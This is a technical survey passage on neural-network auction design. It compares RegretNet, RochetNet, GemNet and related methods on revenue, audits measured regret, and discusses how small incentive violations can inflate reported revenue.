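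| Bidders | Items | Distribution of values | Menu size | Optimal revenue | Better simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 additive | 2 | Uniform on [0,1] | 3 | 0.549 | 0.544 (99.1%) |
| 1 additive | 3 | Uniform on [0,1] | 7 | 0.875 | 0.861 (98.3%) |
| 1 additive | 2 | Uniform on [4,16] and [4,7] | 2 | 9.778 | 9.627 (98.5%) |
| 1 additive | 2 | Uniform on the triangle x + y ≤ 1 | 1 | 0.385 | 0.385 (100%) |
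| 1 additive | 2 | Exponential with rate 1 | 1 | 0.840 | 0.840 (100%) |
| 1 additive | 2 | Density 2(1 − v) on [0,1] | Infinite | 0.3311 | 0.3309 (99.9%) |
| 1 unit-demand | 2 | Uniform on [0,1] | 2 | 0.385 | 0.385 (100%) |
| 2 additive | 2 | 1 or 2, equally likely | 3 | 3.125 | 3.000 (96.0%) |
| 2 additive | 2 | Uniform on [10,11] | 3 | 20.786 | 20.767 (99.9%) |

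## Tests on simulated bidders

Researchers usually test a learned auction on simulated bidders. They choose a value distribution, draw many value profiles from it and train a network on them. Then they draw fresh profiles, run the trained auction assuming every bidder bids truthfully, and average the revenue. If the optimal auction for that distribution is known, they compare the average with its revenue. Otherwise they compare it with what other auctions earn on the same distribution.

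Testing an auction on fresh simulated profiles of bidders' values removes the bias that comes from testing it on the values used to choose it, and the profiles take almost no compute to generate. But the test assumes truthful bidding, so the meaning of its revenue figure depends on how each network deals with misreports.

### RegretNet

RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2017, consists of two neural networks that both receive all the bids. For each item, the allocation network outputs a probability for every bidder and one for leaving the item unsold. These probabilities add up to one, so each item goes to at most one bidder. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of her reported value for what she gets. If she has a 50% chance of an item she values at 0.8, she pays at most 0.4. The auction is therefore individually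 rational whatever the networks learn.

Nothing in this design makes truthful reporting the best choice. Training only encourages it, by minimising

−(average revenue) + Σ λᵢ × (regret of bidder i) + (ρ/2) × (Σ regret of bidder i)²

over batches of profiles. This is the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard way to optimise under constraints. The multiplier λᵢ acts as a price on bidder i's regret. After every 100 updates of the network, λᵢ rises by ρ times the current regret, so the penalty keeps growing for as long as the bidder could gain by misreporting. Early in training the network mostly raises revenue, and later it mostly lowers regret.

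To measure regret, the program has to find each bidder's best false report on each profile. It starts from a guess and moves the report 25 times in the direction that most increases her utility, then saves the result as the starting point for the next pass through the data. With 640,000 training profiles in batches of 128 and up to 80 passes, training takes up to 400,000 network updates and, at 25 moves per update, up to ten million moves. For the final test on 10,000 fresh profiles, Dütting and colleagues used 1,000 random starting points and 2,000 steps.

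### RochetNet

For a single bidder, Dütting and colleagues also built RochetNet, which is exactly truthful. It uses Rochet's result that a bidder's utility in a truthful auction is a convex function of her values, with slopes between 0 and 1. The network represents this function as

u(v) = max(0, w₁·v − p₁, w₂·v − p₂, …, w_J·v − p_J).

Each term is a menu entry, where the vector w_j lists the probability of getting each item and p_j is the price. The zero represents the option to buy nothing. The auction gives the bidder whichever entry is best for her reported values, and since her report does not change the menu, she cannot gain by misreporting.

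Training adjusts the probabilities and price of each menu entry directly. If a small price change makes a bidder switch entries, revenue jumps, which would leave gradient descent without a useful slope. During training, RochetNet therefore replaces the bidder's choice with a weighted average of the entries that strongly favours her best one. In testing, she gets her best entry. With 1,000 entries, training took less than ten minutes.

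### Five solved cases

Dütting and colleagues tested both networks on five distributions with one bidder, two items and a known optimum. The table compares their results with that optimum and with a simple pricing rule. For additive bidders, the rule is the better of selling the items separately and selling them as a bundle at a single price. For unit-demand bidders, it is setting the same price for each item.

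| Bidder and values | Exact optimum | Optimum as published | RegretNet | RochetNet | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, uniform on [0,1] | 0.549 | 0.550 | 0.554 | 0.550 | 0.544 |
| Additive, uniform on [4,16] and [4,7] | 9.778 | 9.781 | 9.734 | 9.779 | 9.627 |
| Additive, uniform on a triangle | 0.385 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.385 |
| Unit-demand, uniform on [0,1] | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.385 |
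| Unit-demand, uniform on [2,3] | 2.133 | 2.137 | 2.137 | 2.136 | 2.113 |

These results supported the use of neural networks in auction design, because the same training procedure came close to solutions that theorists had derived one at a time over decades. But the tests were fairly easy. In the third and fourth cases the simple rule is optimal, so the network only has to find one price. In the second case, which is the most demanding, RegretNet's revenue was 0.5% below the optimum. The simple rule is only 1.5% below it, so RegretNet missed about 30% of the revenue that a more complicated menu could add.

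The published optimum differs slightly from the exact one in every row, by about as much as sampling error would produce in an average over 10,000 profiles. RochetNet's figures rise and fall with it. On the triangle, RochetNet earned 0.388, but no truthful auction can earn more than 0.385 on average, so the excess must be sampling error. All three columns probably come from the same test profiles.

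If so, luck does not explain why RegretNet earned 0.004 more than the published optimum in the first and third cases, because the same lucky profiles would have raised the optimum too. Its regret could explain the difference, even though it was below 0.001. In the optimal menu for two uniform items, one item costs 0.667 and both cost 0.862. An auction could instead sell both items for 0.862 to bidders who would buy only one but value the other at 0.16 or more, provided this does not leave them with a loss. This would change the outcome for about 2% of bidders. Each would pay 0.195 more but could gain at most 0.035 by understating her value for the second item. Under truthful bidding, revenue would rise by 0.004, while average regret would be only 0.0004.

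The seller gains much more than the bidder loses because the bidder is nearly indifferent between two options with very different prices. If these bidders did misreport, revenue would fall back to the optimum. In this example, the false gain in revenue grows roughly with the square root of average regret, so reducing regret to a quarter only halves the gain.

### What allocation plots add

Since menus with different prices can earn almost the same revenue, Dütting and colleagues also plotted the probability of getting each item against the bidder's two values, and drew the boundaries of the optimal auction on top. Both networks reproduced the optimal auction's main regions. RochetNet's boundaries were sharp because a bidder switches from one menu entry to another at an exact point, while RegretNet's were blurred because its allocation probabilities change smoothly with the bids.

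An auction with two bidders and two items has four values, so a two-dimensional plot can show only a slice of it. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) fixes the second bidder's values at 0 and 0.6 and plots what the first bidder gets. Over a large region where GemNet sells the first bidder one item, AMenuNet, a rival network described below, sells her nothing. With three bidders and three items, AMenuNet even gives a bidder with values 0.6, 0 and 0.3 the item that is worthless to her, although both other bidders value it at 0.2. A revenue figure alone would show that AMenuNet earns less, but not at which bidder values it loses the money.

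### Learned menus as a source of conjectures

Theorists can also use learned auctions to look for patterns before attempting a proof. In 2013, Daskalakis and colleagues conjectured that when a single additive bidder has independent uniform values for two items, the values at which she gets zero utility under the optimal menu form a pentagon. For values on [0,1], for example, she buys nothing if both values are below 0.667 and their sum is below 0.862, a region shaped like a square with one corner cut off. Dütting and colleagues trained RochetNet on various uniform distributions and always found a pentagon, or a degenerate version of one with fewer sides.

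GemNet extends this use to several bidders. For two additive bidders and two items with values uniform on [0,1], where the optimum is still unknown, the first bidder's learned menu is similar in structure to the known solution for a single bidder. With three bidders and three items, the learned menu resembles the straight-jacket auction when the two rivals have the same values, and becomes lopsided when their values differ. Wang and colleagues conjecture that these structures are essentially optimal.

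If a truthful network earned clearly more than an auction conjectured to be optimal, the conjecture would be false. A learned menu that agrees with the conjecture is weaker evidence, because several structures may earn nearly the same revenue. The infinite menu for density 2(1 − v) earns only 0.0002 more than a single bundle price, so training on revenue would do little to push a network towards it. Someone who looked only at the learned menu might conjecture that bundling was optimal.

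### Simple rivals

When the optimum is unknown, researchers compare the network with other auctions. The simplest rivals are item-wise Myerson and bundled Myerson, and which of them is stronger depends on the setting. Dütting and colleagues report these figures for one additive bidder and ten items uniform on [0,1]:

- item-wise Myerson earned 2.495
- bundled Myerson earned 3.457
- RochetNet earned 3.459
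- RegretNet earned 3.461, with regret below 0.003

Both networks earned 39% more than separate sale but only about 0.1% more than bundling. Reporting only the first comparison would make the networks look far more useful than they are here. With many bidders, competition makes separate sale stronger than bundling, and it becomes optimal as the number of bidders grows. RegretNet also earned more than both rules in tests with ten items and either three or five bidders.

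### Affine maximisers

Affine maximiser auctions are harder to beat because a program can tune the bidders' weights and the bonuses for particular allocations. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0,1] for one item, with equal weights and a bonus of 1/2 for keeping the item. The seller sells only to a bidder who values the item at 1/2 or more, and the winner pays the higher of 1/2 and her rival's value, as in Myerson's auction. An affine maximiser is DSIC whatever its weights and bonuses, so a program can choose them purely for revenue.

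Dütting and colleagues compared RegretNet with the best auctions that Sandholm and Likhodedov had found in two restricted families. One family, VVCA, gives each bidder her own weight and bonuses, while the other, the bidder-symmetric family, treats all bidders alike.

| Two bidders and two items | RegretNet | VVCA | Bidder-symmetric family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, values uniform on [0,1] | 0.878 | 0.860 | 0.862 |
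| Values uniform on [1,2], with a random bonus or penalty for owning both | 2.871 | 2.741 | 2.765 |
| The same, but one bidder's values uniform on [1,5] | 4.270 | 4.209 | 3.748 |

The symmetric family did badly in the last row, where the bidders differ. RegretNet beat the better family by 1.4% to 3.8%, with regret below 0.001 each time. Dütting and colleagues considered it highly unlikely that such small regret explained the lead, since similar regret had raised revenue by only 0.7% in the first solved case. Their reasoning depends on regret inflating revenue by about the same share in both settings, which may not be true. GemNet, a later method that is exactly truthful, also earns about 0.88 in the first row, which supports their conclusion for that row.

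### Why beating a rival does not bound the revenue gap

In the first row, RegretNet's revenue is 0.016 higher than the better rival's. If RegretNet's auction were truthful, the rival's revenue would be at least 0.016 below the optimum. The lead would not limit how far RegretNet itself falls short, because the table would be the same whether the optimum were 0.879 or 0.95.

When Dütting and colleagues ran this test, a simple upper bound on revenue was the expected sum of the highest value for each item, which is 1.333, so an auction earning 0.878 might have been collecting only 66% of the optimum. Comparing it with more rival auctions would not have ruled this out, because each rival's revenue is only another lower bound on the optimum. That required a tighter upper bound, and Jiang and colleagues have since certified one of 0.892 for this setting.

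VVCA, the bidder-symmetric family and AMenuNet earn 0.860, 0.862 and 0.863 in this setting. These similar results do not establish an upper bound on revenue, because all three methods search affine maximisers and probably share the same approximation error.

### Discretised linear programs

A linear program avoids this limitation by searching every auction on a finite grid of values. For each profile of values on the grid, it has a variable for each bidder's probability of getting each item and a variable for each bidder's payment. Revenue and the conditions for truthfulness and individual rationality are all linear in these variables, so a solver can find the exact optimum for the grid, without the optimisation error of a neural network.

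The drawback is that the program quickly becomes very large. With two bidders, three items and five levels per value, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 profiles. Each profile needs eight variables, and each bidder has 124 possible false reports, which gives 125,000 variables and almost four million truthfulness conditions. Dütting and colleagues needed 69 hours to solve this program, compared with about nine hours to train RegretNet. They could not solve it for any finer grid within a week. Ten levels would have meant a million profiles and two billion conditions.

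A coarse grid also distorts the revenue figure. Suppose one bidder has a value uniform on [0,1] for one item, and the program rounds it up to the next tenth. A price of 0.5 seems to sell 60% of the time and to earn 0.30. Real bidders accept it only half the time, so it earns 0.25. The program has found the right price, but the revenue it reports is 20% too high. With several items the error can be much larger. Jiang and colleagues give the exact optimum on grids for two bidders and two items, with values rounded up:

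| Levels per value | Optimal revenue on the grid |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.563 |
| 4 | 1.228 |
| 8 | 1.057 |
| 10 | 1.021 |

The first row is the solved case with values of 1 or 2, scaled down by half. With ten levels, the grid optimum is still 17% above the revenue of the best known truthful auction for continuous values. Jiang and colleagues could not solve the program with twelve levels.

Coarse rounding also explains why the linear program appeared to beat RegretNet with two bidders and three items, earning 1.53 against 1.291. Dütting and colleagues rounded each new value to the nearest level and ran the grid auction on the result, so rounding up could make a bidder pay more than the items were worth to her. The auction would not have earned 1.53 from bidders who could refuse to take part.

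With one bidder, the seller can repair such an auction by rounding values down and slightly discounting the prices. Wang and colleagues note that this repair does not work with several bidders. For small problems, though, a fine grid can be an excellent benchmark. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) uses one for two correlated bidders and a single item. With values rounded down to the nearest 0.01, the grid auction's average revenue over 17 distributions was within 0.15% of an upper bound.

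### Truthful networks for several bidders

RochetNet handles only one bidder. With several, the auction can offer each bidder a menu that depends on her rivals' bids, and she still cannot gain by misreporting. But two bidders may choose entries that contain the same item. If the seller took the item away from one of them, her outcome would no longer be her best choice from a fixed menu, and she might gain by misreporting.

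AMenuNet avoids this problem by using a single list of joint allocations. Earlier affine maximisers considered every way of assigning the items or leaving them unsold, which is about a million (4¹⁰) allocations for three bidders and ten items. In *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design*, Duan, Sun and colleagues (2023) fix the length of the list in advance and train a transformer to choose the allocations, their bonuses and the bidders' weights. The transformer receives only public information about the bidders and items, not the bids, so the result is an ordinary affine maximiser and exactly DSIC.

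Duan and colleagues justify the restriction to affine maximisers by citing a theorem that, with some qualifications, every DSIC multi-item auction is almost an affine maximiser. Those qualifications matter for revenue. GemNet earns about 1.5% more than AMenuNet with two bidders and two uniform items, and both are exactly truthful.

GemNet keeps the separate menus and deals with clashes in three steps:

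1. For each bidder, a network reads the rivals' bids and produces a menu, usually with 300 entries. Training rewards revenue and penalises menus that lead bidders to choose the same item.
2. After training, the program goes through a grid of value profiles and looks for remaining clashes. Where it finds one, it raises the prices of the conflicting entries until the bidder prefers an entry that is still available. A mixed-integer linear program, which combines yes-or-no choices with linear conditions, finds the smallest price changes that work.
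3. The program leaves a safety margin at each grid point. Since there is a limit on how fast the networks' menus can change as bids change, a large enough margin rules out clashes between grid points as well.

The second step always has a solution, because the program can raise every entry's price until the bidder buys nothing. The price changes depend only on the rivals' bids, so the auction stays exactly truthful. The repair is practical because training has removed most clashes. For two bidders and two items, Wang and colleagues cut the average number of yes-or-no variables in each program from 548,866 to 28, mainly by skipping grid points and menu entries that needed no change.

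*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions* trains a small network to choose the winner of a single-item auction. An allocation rule can be made truthful if a winner who raises her bid always remains the winner, in which case she should pay the lowest bid that would still have won. The method uses a mixed-integer program to search all possible bids for violations of this condition, and trains the network on any it finds. If violations remain, it raises the winner's price to a level above which she always wins.

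The table sorts the methods by whether they guarantee truthfulness.

| Method | Where it applies | Exactly truthful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | Several bidders and items | No | Training only penalises regret |
| RochetNet | One bidder | Yes | The menu does not depend on her report |
| AMenuNet | Several bidders and items | Yes | Every affine maximiser is DSIC |
| GemNet | Several bidders and items | Yes | Menus ignore the bidder's own report, and price changes prevent clashes |
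| Verified network (2026) | Several bidders, one item | Yes | A program checks or repairs the allocation rule |

An and Du describe other recent networks that build on RegretNet. RegretFormer (2022) replaces the basic layers with attention and lets the designer set a budget for regret. JTransNet (2025) uses transformers for joint auctions, which sell several related opportunities at once. Better architectures can raise revenue or make training easier, but they do not turn the regret penalty into a guarantee of zero regret.

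### Revenue tables that mix the two kinds

Many papers list truthful and approximately truthful auctions in the same revenue table. These figures come from Wang and colleagues. The last column gives the better of the RegretNet and RegretFormer results, with its measured regret in brackets.

| Bidders and items | Item-wise Myerson | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet or RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
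| 2 bidders, 2 items, uniform | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 (0.0005) |
| 2 bidders, 5 items, uniform | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 (0.0015) |
| 3 bidders, 3 items, uniform | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 (0.0018) |
| 3 bidders, 5 items, uniform | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 (0.0110) |
| 3 bidders, 1 item, irregular | 2.368 | 2.337 | 2.346 | 2.531 (0.0078) |

The last row has a known optimum, because Myerson's auction with ironing is optimal among truthful auctions for one item. The approximately truthful network appears to earn 7% more, so ranking the methods by revenue would put it first. The excess is 0.16, about twenty times the measured regret. This may be partly because the search missed profitable misreports, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is possible. Nearly indifferent bidders can also produce a large excess, as in the example with two items.

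No simple correction would make the two kinds comparable. Subtracting regret from revenue would remove almost none of the 0.16. Regret also doesn't always raise the revenue figure. With three bidders and five items, the approximately truthful network had the highest regret in the table but earned slightly less than item-wise Myerson, presumably because training went badly.

*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions* criticises a 2025 paper by Huo and colleagues for treating RegretNet's revenue as the gold standard while using a second-price auction without a reserve as the baseline. A truthful auction may be unable to match RegretNet's revenue, and an auction without a reserve is easy to beat, so a result between the two gives little information about the distance to the optimum.

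Comparisons between auctions are fairer if every auction is first made truthful. For a single item, *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions* makes RegretNet truthful by keeping a small version of the allocation network, repairing any violations, discarding the payment network and calculating the correct payments from the allocation. The table shows average shortfalls from an upper bound on revenue for correlated bidders.

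| Bidders | Truthful RegretNet | Second-price auction with the best reserve | Verified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.2% | 0.26% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 0.36% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 0.87% |

With five bidders, the truthful version of RegretNet earns less than a second-price auction with only one number to tune. Verification requires a small network, which may partly explain the lower revenue, so the result does not show how much revenue a full-sized RegretNet would lose.

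### When the rival is wrong

A comparison also depends on the researchers implementing the rival method correctly. Wang and colleagues tested GemNet on a case Yao had solved, with two additive bidders and two items. Each bidder values each item at 3 with probability 0.3 and at a higher number b with probability 0.7. GemNet was the only learned auction in the comparison to match the optimal revenue to four decimal places for b = 7, 5, 4 and 3.5.

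Their figures for item-wise Myerson, however, cannot be right. For b = 4 they report 5.461, less than the 6.982 they report for selling each item in a second-price auction. Item-wise Myerson is the best auction for each item taken separately, so it cannot earn less than that. The virtual value of a low bid is 3 − (0.7/0.3) × 1, or 0.667, so the correct revenue is

2 × (0.91 × 4 + 0.09 × 0.667) = 7.40.

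The reported figures for all four values of b match what the seller would earn by charging b − 1 and selling only to bidders with the high value, which suggests a mistake in the baseline.

| High value b | Optimum | GemNet | Item-wise Myerson, as reported | Item-wise Myerson, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.740 | 12.740 | 10.922 | 12.740 |
| 5 | 9.150 | 9.150 | 7.283 | 9.100 |
| 4 | 7.477 | 7.477 | 5.461 | 7.400 |
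| 3.5 | 6.722 | 6.722 | 4.549 | 6.700 |

For b = 7, item-wise Myerson is itself optimal, so GemNet has rediscovered the simplest alternative. For b = 4, GemNet earns 1% more than item-wise Myerson, compared with 37% more than the published baseline. This is still a success, because no auction that sells the items separately can earn GemNet's 7.477. But the improvements tested in this case are small, and comparing with the published baseline makes them look large.

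When b = 7, AMenuNet earned 10.285, or 81% of the optimum. An affine maximiser with a suitable bonus for leaving items unsold could sell each item for 7 and earn the full optimum. AMenuNet's shortfall therefore comes from training or from the list of allocations it learned, rather than from its restriction to affine maximisers.

### Standard benchmarks

Dütting and colleagues ended their paper by calling for "standardized benchmarking suites" as one way to help the field reach industrial scale. They also published the code for their experiments. Later papers have reused many of their settings, so the field has a set of shared examples. Wang and colleagues took most of their multi-bidder settings from earlier work.

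Results can be hard to compare even when papers use the same settings. For two bidders and two uniform items, Dütting and colleagues report 0.878 for RegretNet, while Wang and colleagues list 0.908 under the same name because they take the better of two networks. Wang and colleagues give GemNet's revenue as 0.878 in their table and 0.8979 in their text, and Jiang and colleagues later give it as 0.876. The 0.8979 figure must be wrong, because it exceeds the certified upper bound for truthful auctions. The leads under discussion in this setting are only about 0.015, which is smaller than the differences in reported revenue for a single auction.

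Dütting and colleagues tested on 10,000 profiles, and Wang and colleagues on 200,000. Wang and colleagues evaluated their network on the test set every 200 passes and chose the version with the highest revenue among those with few clashes. This biases the measured revenue upwards, though only slightly with so many profiles. Measuring the chosen version on a separate set would remove the bias.

*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions* offers a broader collection of 65 distributions with correlated values for single-item auctions, with code. Most are grids that assign a different density to each cell, so a program can calculate revenue curves exactly. Seven use magic squares, in which every row and column has the same sum, so each bidder's value is uniform on its own. A seller who ignored the correlation would run a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, and any truthful auction that earns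 more must exploit the correlation. On these seven distributions, the verified network earned 4% more than the second-price auction with the best reserve.

Another twelve distributions are adversarial, meaning that a search program designed them to be difficult for the method. On two of these, 100 training runs each, using hundreds of hours of computation, failed to produce an auction that was both truthful and nearly optimal. The method succeeded only after it also trained on the violations it had found and repaired the remaining ones. Randomly generated distributions would not have revealed that retraining can fail, because retraining from a new starting point was enough on most of them.

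## Checking whether learned auctions are truthful

The revenue reported for a network such as RegretNet assumes truthful bidding, so it is meaningful only if bidders have little to gain by misreporting. Regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting, is much harder to measure than revenue, which takes one run of the auction per value profile. Measuring regret requires finding each bidder's best misreport on each profile, and with ten items and 1,000 possible reports per item, there are 10^30 reports to try.

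Researchers instead use gradient ascent to improve one or more starting reports step by step, and keep the best result. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that measured regret never exceeds true regret, because every gain the search finds is real. However, measured regret can be far below true regret.

Suppose a network sells one item for 0.7 to a bidder who reports more than 0.75, and for 0.5 to a bidder who reports between 0.5 and 0.75. A bidder with value 0.8 would save 0.2 by reporting 0.6. But a search for profitable misreports that starts at 0.8 stops immediately and records zero regret, because small changes to the report don't affect her utility. A random start has a one-in-four chance of landing in the profitable range. If a misreport were profitable only when her reports for five items all fell in such ranges, the chance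 would be about one in a thousand, and 1,000 random starts would still all miss 38% of the time. Real networks respond more smoothly, but the search still slows where utility is nearly flat.

Training can make profitable misreports harder to find, because it penalises only those that the search finds. A fall in measured regret may therefore mean that profitable misreports have disappeared, or only that the search now misses them. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, draw a parallel with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool an image classifier. Gradient searches for adversarial examples often settle on weak attacks, and the results depend heavily on the optimiser.

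### An audit of four networks

In January 2026, You and colleagues re-measured the regret of RegretNet, RegretFormer and two other networks. One was ALGnet, from Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction learning as a two-player game*, which trains a second network to propose misreports. The other was CITransNet, a transformer that also uses public information about bidders and items. The original papers had used very different searches:

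| Network | Starting points | Steps from each | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 |

Each step moves a report by the learning rate times the slope of the bidder's utility. With ALGnet's settings, if the slope stays at 0.1, the report moves by only 0.03 in total.

You and colleagues then applied three of these searches to three of the networks, in auctions with three bidders, ten items and uniform values. The table gives the regret found, in thousandths.

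| Search used | Regret found in RegretNet | Regret found in ALGnet | Regret found in RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet's | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet's | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer's | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

No search found the most regret in every network. RegretNet's search found the most in RegretNet and ALGnet, but in RegretFormer, ALGnet's search, which takes small steps, found 14 times as much as RegretNet's. Each figure is a lower estimate of the true regret, so the largest in each column is the closest.

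For ALGnet, the main problem was that the search stopped too early. With 300 starts, measured regret was 0.00014 after 100 steps, 0.00156 after the standard 300 and 0.00467 after 2,000. Using 1,000 starts raised regret only to 0.00478, but took nearly 48 hours. With five bidders, the same search took 217 hours. Such a plateau is reassuring but proves little, because a different kind of search may find more regret.

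You et al. also propose a test that takes little compute and can prove that a search has underestimated regret. For each item, the test tries 1,000 reports while keeping the bidder's other reports truthful, so ten items take 10,000 trials per bidder and profile. The largest gain it finds is a lower bound on regret. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, this bound was 0.00217. The published search had reported 0.00156, so it had missed even some misreports about a single item.

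Adding up the gains from misreporting each item's value separately gives another quick estimate, but not a bound. The sum is too high if the misreports are different ways to get the same saving, and too low if they work only together, as when an auction gives a discount only to bidders who understate two values at once.

The single-item results are more useful as starting points. The guided search starts from the report that combines the best misreport for every item, and from the reports that each change just one item, which makes 11 starting points for ten items. For RegretFormer, You and colleagues added 240 more: random reports, and random variations on the truthful and combined ones. Gradient ascent then improves each one. On ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, this found a regret of 0.00525 in 1.2 hours, matching the 217-hour search. With two bidders and two items, where trying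 every report on a fine grid is feasible, it found a regret of 0.00071, compared with 0.00072 from the exhaustive search.

The next table gives the regret reported with each network's original search, followed by the regret from the guided search, both in thousandths.

| Bidders and items | RegretNet | ALGnet | RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.27 → 0.28 | 1.21 → 1.71 |
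| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.26 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.59 → 21.65 |
| 2 bidders, 5 items | – | – | 1.54 → 42.55 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | 1.62 → 1.62 | 1.56 → 4.73 | 5.17 → 365.80 |
| 5 bidders, 10 items | 4.72 → 5.25 | 2.48 → 5.19 | – |

RegretNet's original regret figures were mostly accurate. On rechecking, only the figure for the largest setting rose, by 11%. ALGnet's were accurate with two items but much too low with ten, which changes its comparison with RegretNet. With five bidders, ALGnet appeared to have about half of RegretNet's regret, but the two are almost equal. With three bidders, they appeared equal, but ALGnet has about three times as much. CITransNet's regret rose from 0.00011 to 0.00069 with two bidders and five items, and from 0.00024 to 0.00482 with three bidders and ten items.

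RegretFormer's results are far worse. With three bidders and ten items, its revenue is 6.18, or about 2.06 per bidder. A bidder could gain 0.366 on average by misreporting, about 18% of what she pays. With two bidders and two items, its revenue of 0.902 is above the upper bound of 0.892 certified by Jiang and colleagues, so it is not truthful. A version trained with a stricter limit on regret had a reported regret of 0.00004 in that setting, but the guided search found 0.0183, over 450 times as much. That version earned 0.862, less than the exactly truthful GemNet.

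The audit also casts doubt on earlier comparisons. For auctions with two bidders, Wang and colleagues listed revenue of 0.908 with two items and 2.437 with five for the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer. These revenues and the regret listed with them are close to what RegretFormer's original search gives, so here too the true regret is probably much higher than the listed figure.

### How much revenue a small regret can buy

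Even an accurate regret figure is hard to interpret. With one bidder, discounting the prices makes any approximately truthful auction exactly truthful, with a limited loss of revenue. Rahme and colleagues credit this argument to Noam Nisan.

The seller lists every outcome the auction could produce, cuts every price by the same share h, and lets the bidder choose. Because the menu is fixed, the bidder cannot gain by misreporting. The discount is larger on more expensive entries. A 4% discount takes 0.034 off a price of 0.862 but only 0.027 off a price of 0.667, so a bidder who would have gained less than 0.008 by switching to the cheaper entry now prefers the more expensive one.

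For the general case, let p be the price the bidder would have paid under truthful reporting and r her regret. Suppose that she now chooses an entry whose original price was p′. Two facts limit how small p′ can be:

- At the original prices, switching to this entry would have gained her at most r.
- At the discounted prices, switching does not make her worse off, since she chose it.

The discount changes her gain from switching by h(p′ − p), so h(p′ − p) ≥ −r, which means p′ ≥ p − r/h. She pays (1 − h)p′. Averaging over her values, with expected regret e, gives

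new revenue ≥ (1 − h)(Rev − e/h).

A larger discount keeps more bidders from switching but loses more revenue on every sale. The best discount is h = √(e/Rev), which guarantees revenue of at least (√Rev − √e)².

RegretNet's revenue with one bidder and two uniform items was 0.554, with regret below 0.001. At a regret of 0.001, the best discount is 4.2%, which guarantees revenue of only about 0.508. Brustle and colleagues state the result with a discount equal to the square root of the regret, which does not depend on the revenue and guarantees 0.506 here. Both guarantees are well below the 0.544 that a single bundle price earns. For the guarantee to reach 0.544, regret would have to be about 0.00004.

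The same inequality limits how far regret can inflate revenue. The best truthful auction earns 0.549, so an auction with regret 0.001 can earn at most (√0.549 + √0.001)², or about 0.597. RegretNet exceeded the published optimum by 0.004, less than a tenth of the excess this limit allows. The comparison with the known optimum therefore ruled out a large inflation of revenue, which the small regret alone could not do.

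For a single bidder, the seller can estimate revenue by simulation instead of relying on the worst case. A program can build the discounted menu from the network's outcomes on a grid of reports, add the option to buy nothing, and let simulated bidders choose from it. Their average payment estimates the revenue of an exactly truthful auction. The program can repeat this with several discounts.

The square root in these formulas arises because small gains from misreporting add up. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (2020) gives an example with one bidder with m equally likely types, ordered so that each type could gain ε by reporting the type just below. To remove these gains without reducing the total value that the auction creates, the seller in the example can adjust only the prices. The second type's price must fall by ε. This makes the second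 type's outcome more attractive to the third type, whose price must then fall by 2ε, and so on up the list. The average revenue loss is at least (m − 1)ε/2, which is about 0.05 for 100 types and ε = 0.001.

Balseiro, Besbes and Castro (2021), in *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, work out how much extra revenue a seller can earn from one buyer and one item if the buyer accepts any outcome within ε of her best. The gain depends on how quickly revenue falls as the price moves away from its optimum. If the loss grows like the distance to the power α, the largest possible gain is of order ε^(α/(2α − 1)), which is nearly proportional to ε when the peak is sharp (α close to 1) and approaches √ε when the peak is very flat (α large).

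For values uniform on [0,1], a price v loses (v − 1/2)² in revenue compared with the best price, 1/2, so α = 2 and the gain is of order ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 0.01 at ε = 0.001, compared with 0.032 for √ε. The seller needs lotteries to gain this much, because the gain without them is only proportional to ε. RegretNet's allocation probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so its outputs include such lotteries.

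### Several bidders

Rahme and colleagues use (√Rev − √e)², where Rev is revenue and e is regret, to compare auctions that differ in both. By this measure, raising revenue from 1.00 to 1.01 is not worthwhile if regret doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, because the score falls from 0.81 to about 0.75. For several bidders, they apply the same formula to total revenue and total regret. They also train ALGnet on a version of it, so ALGnet doesn't need the penalty schedule that RegretNet does.

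The table gives this score for the audited networks with three bidders and ten items, assuming the regret figures are averages per bidder. Item-wise Myerson has no regret, so its score equals its revenue.

| Auction | Revenue | Score with reported regret | Score after guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-wise Myerson | 5.31 | 5.31 | 5.31 |
| RegretNet | 5.54 | 5.22 | 5.22 |
| ALGnet | 5.55 | 5.23 | 5.00 |
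| RegretFormer | 6.18 | 5.58 | 2.07 |

RegretFormer drops from first place to last, and selling the items separately now scores highest. The score is pessimistic, so RegretNet may still be the better auction. With several bidders, the score is also only a rule of thumb, because nobody has proved that a DSIC auction with that revenue exists.

The one-bidder argument breaks down because, after a discount, two bidders may choose menu entries that include the same item.

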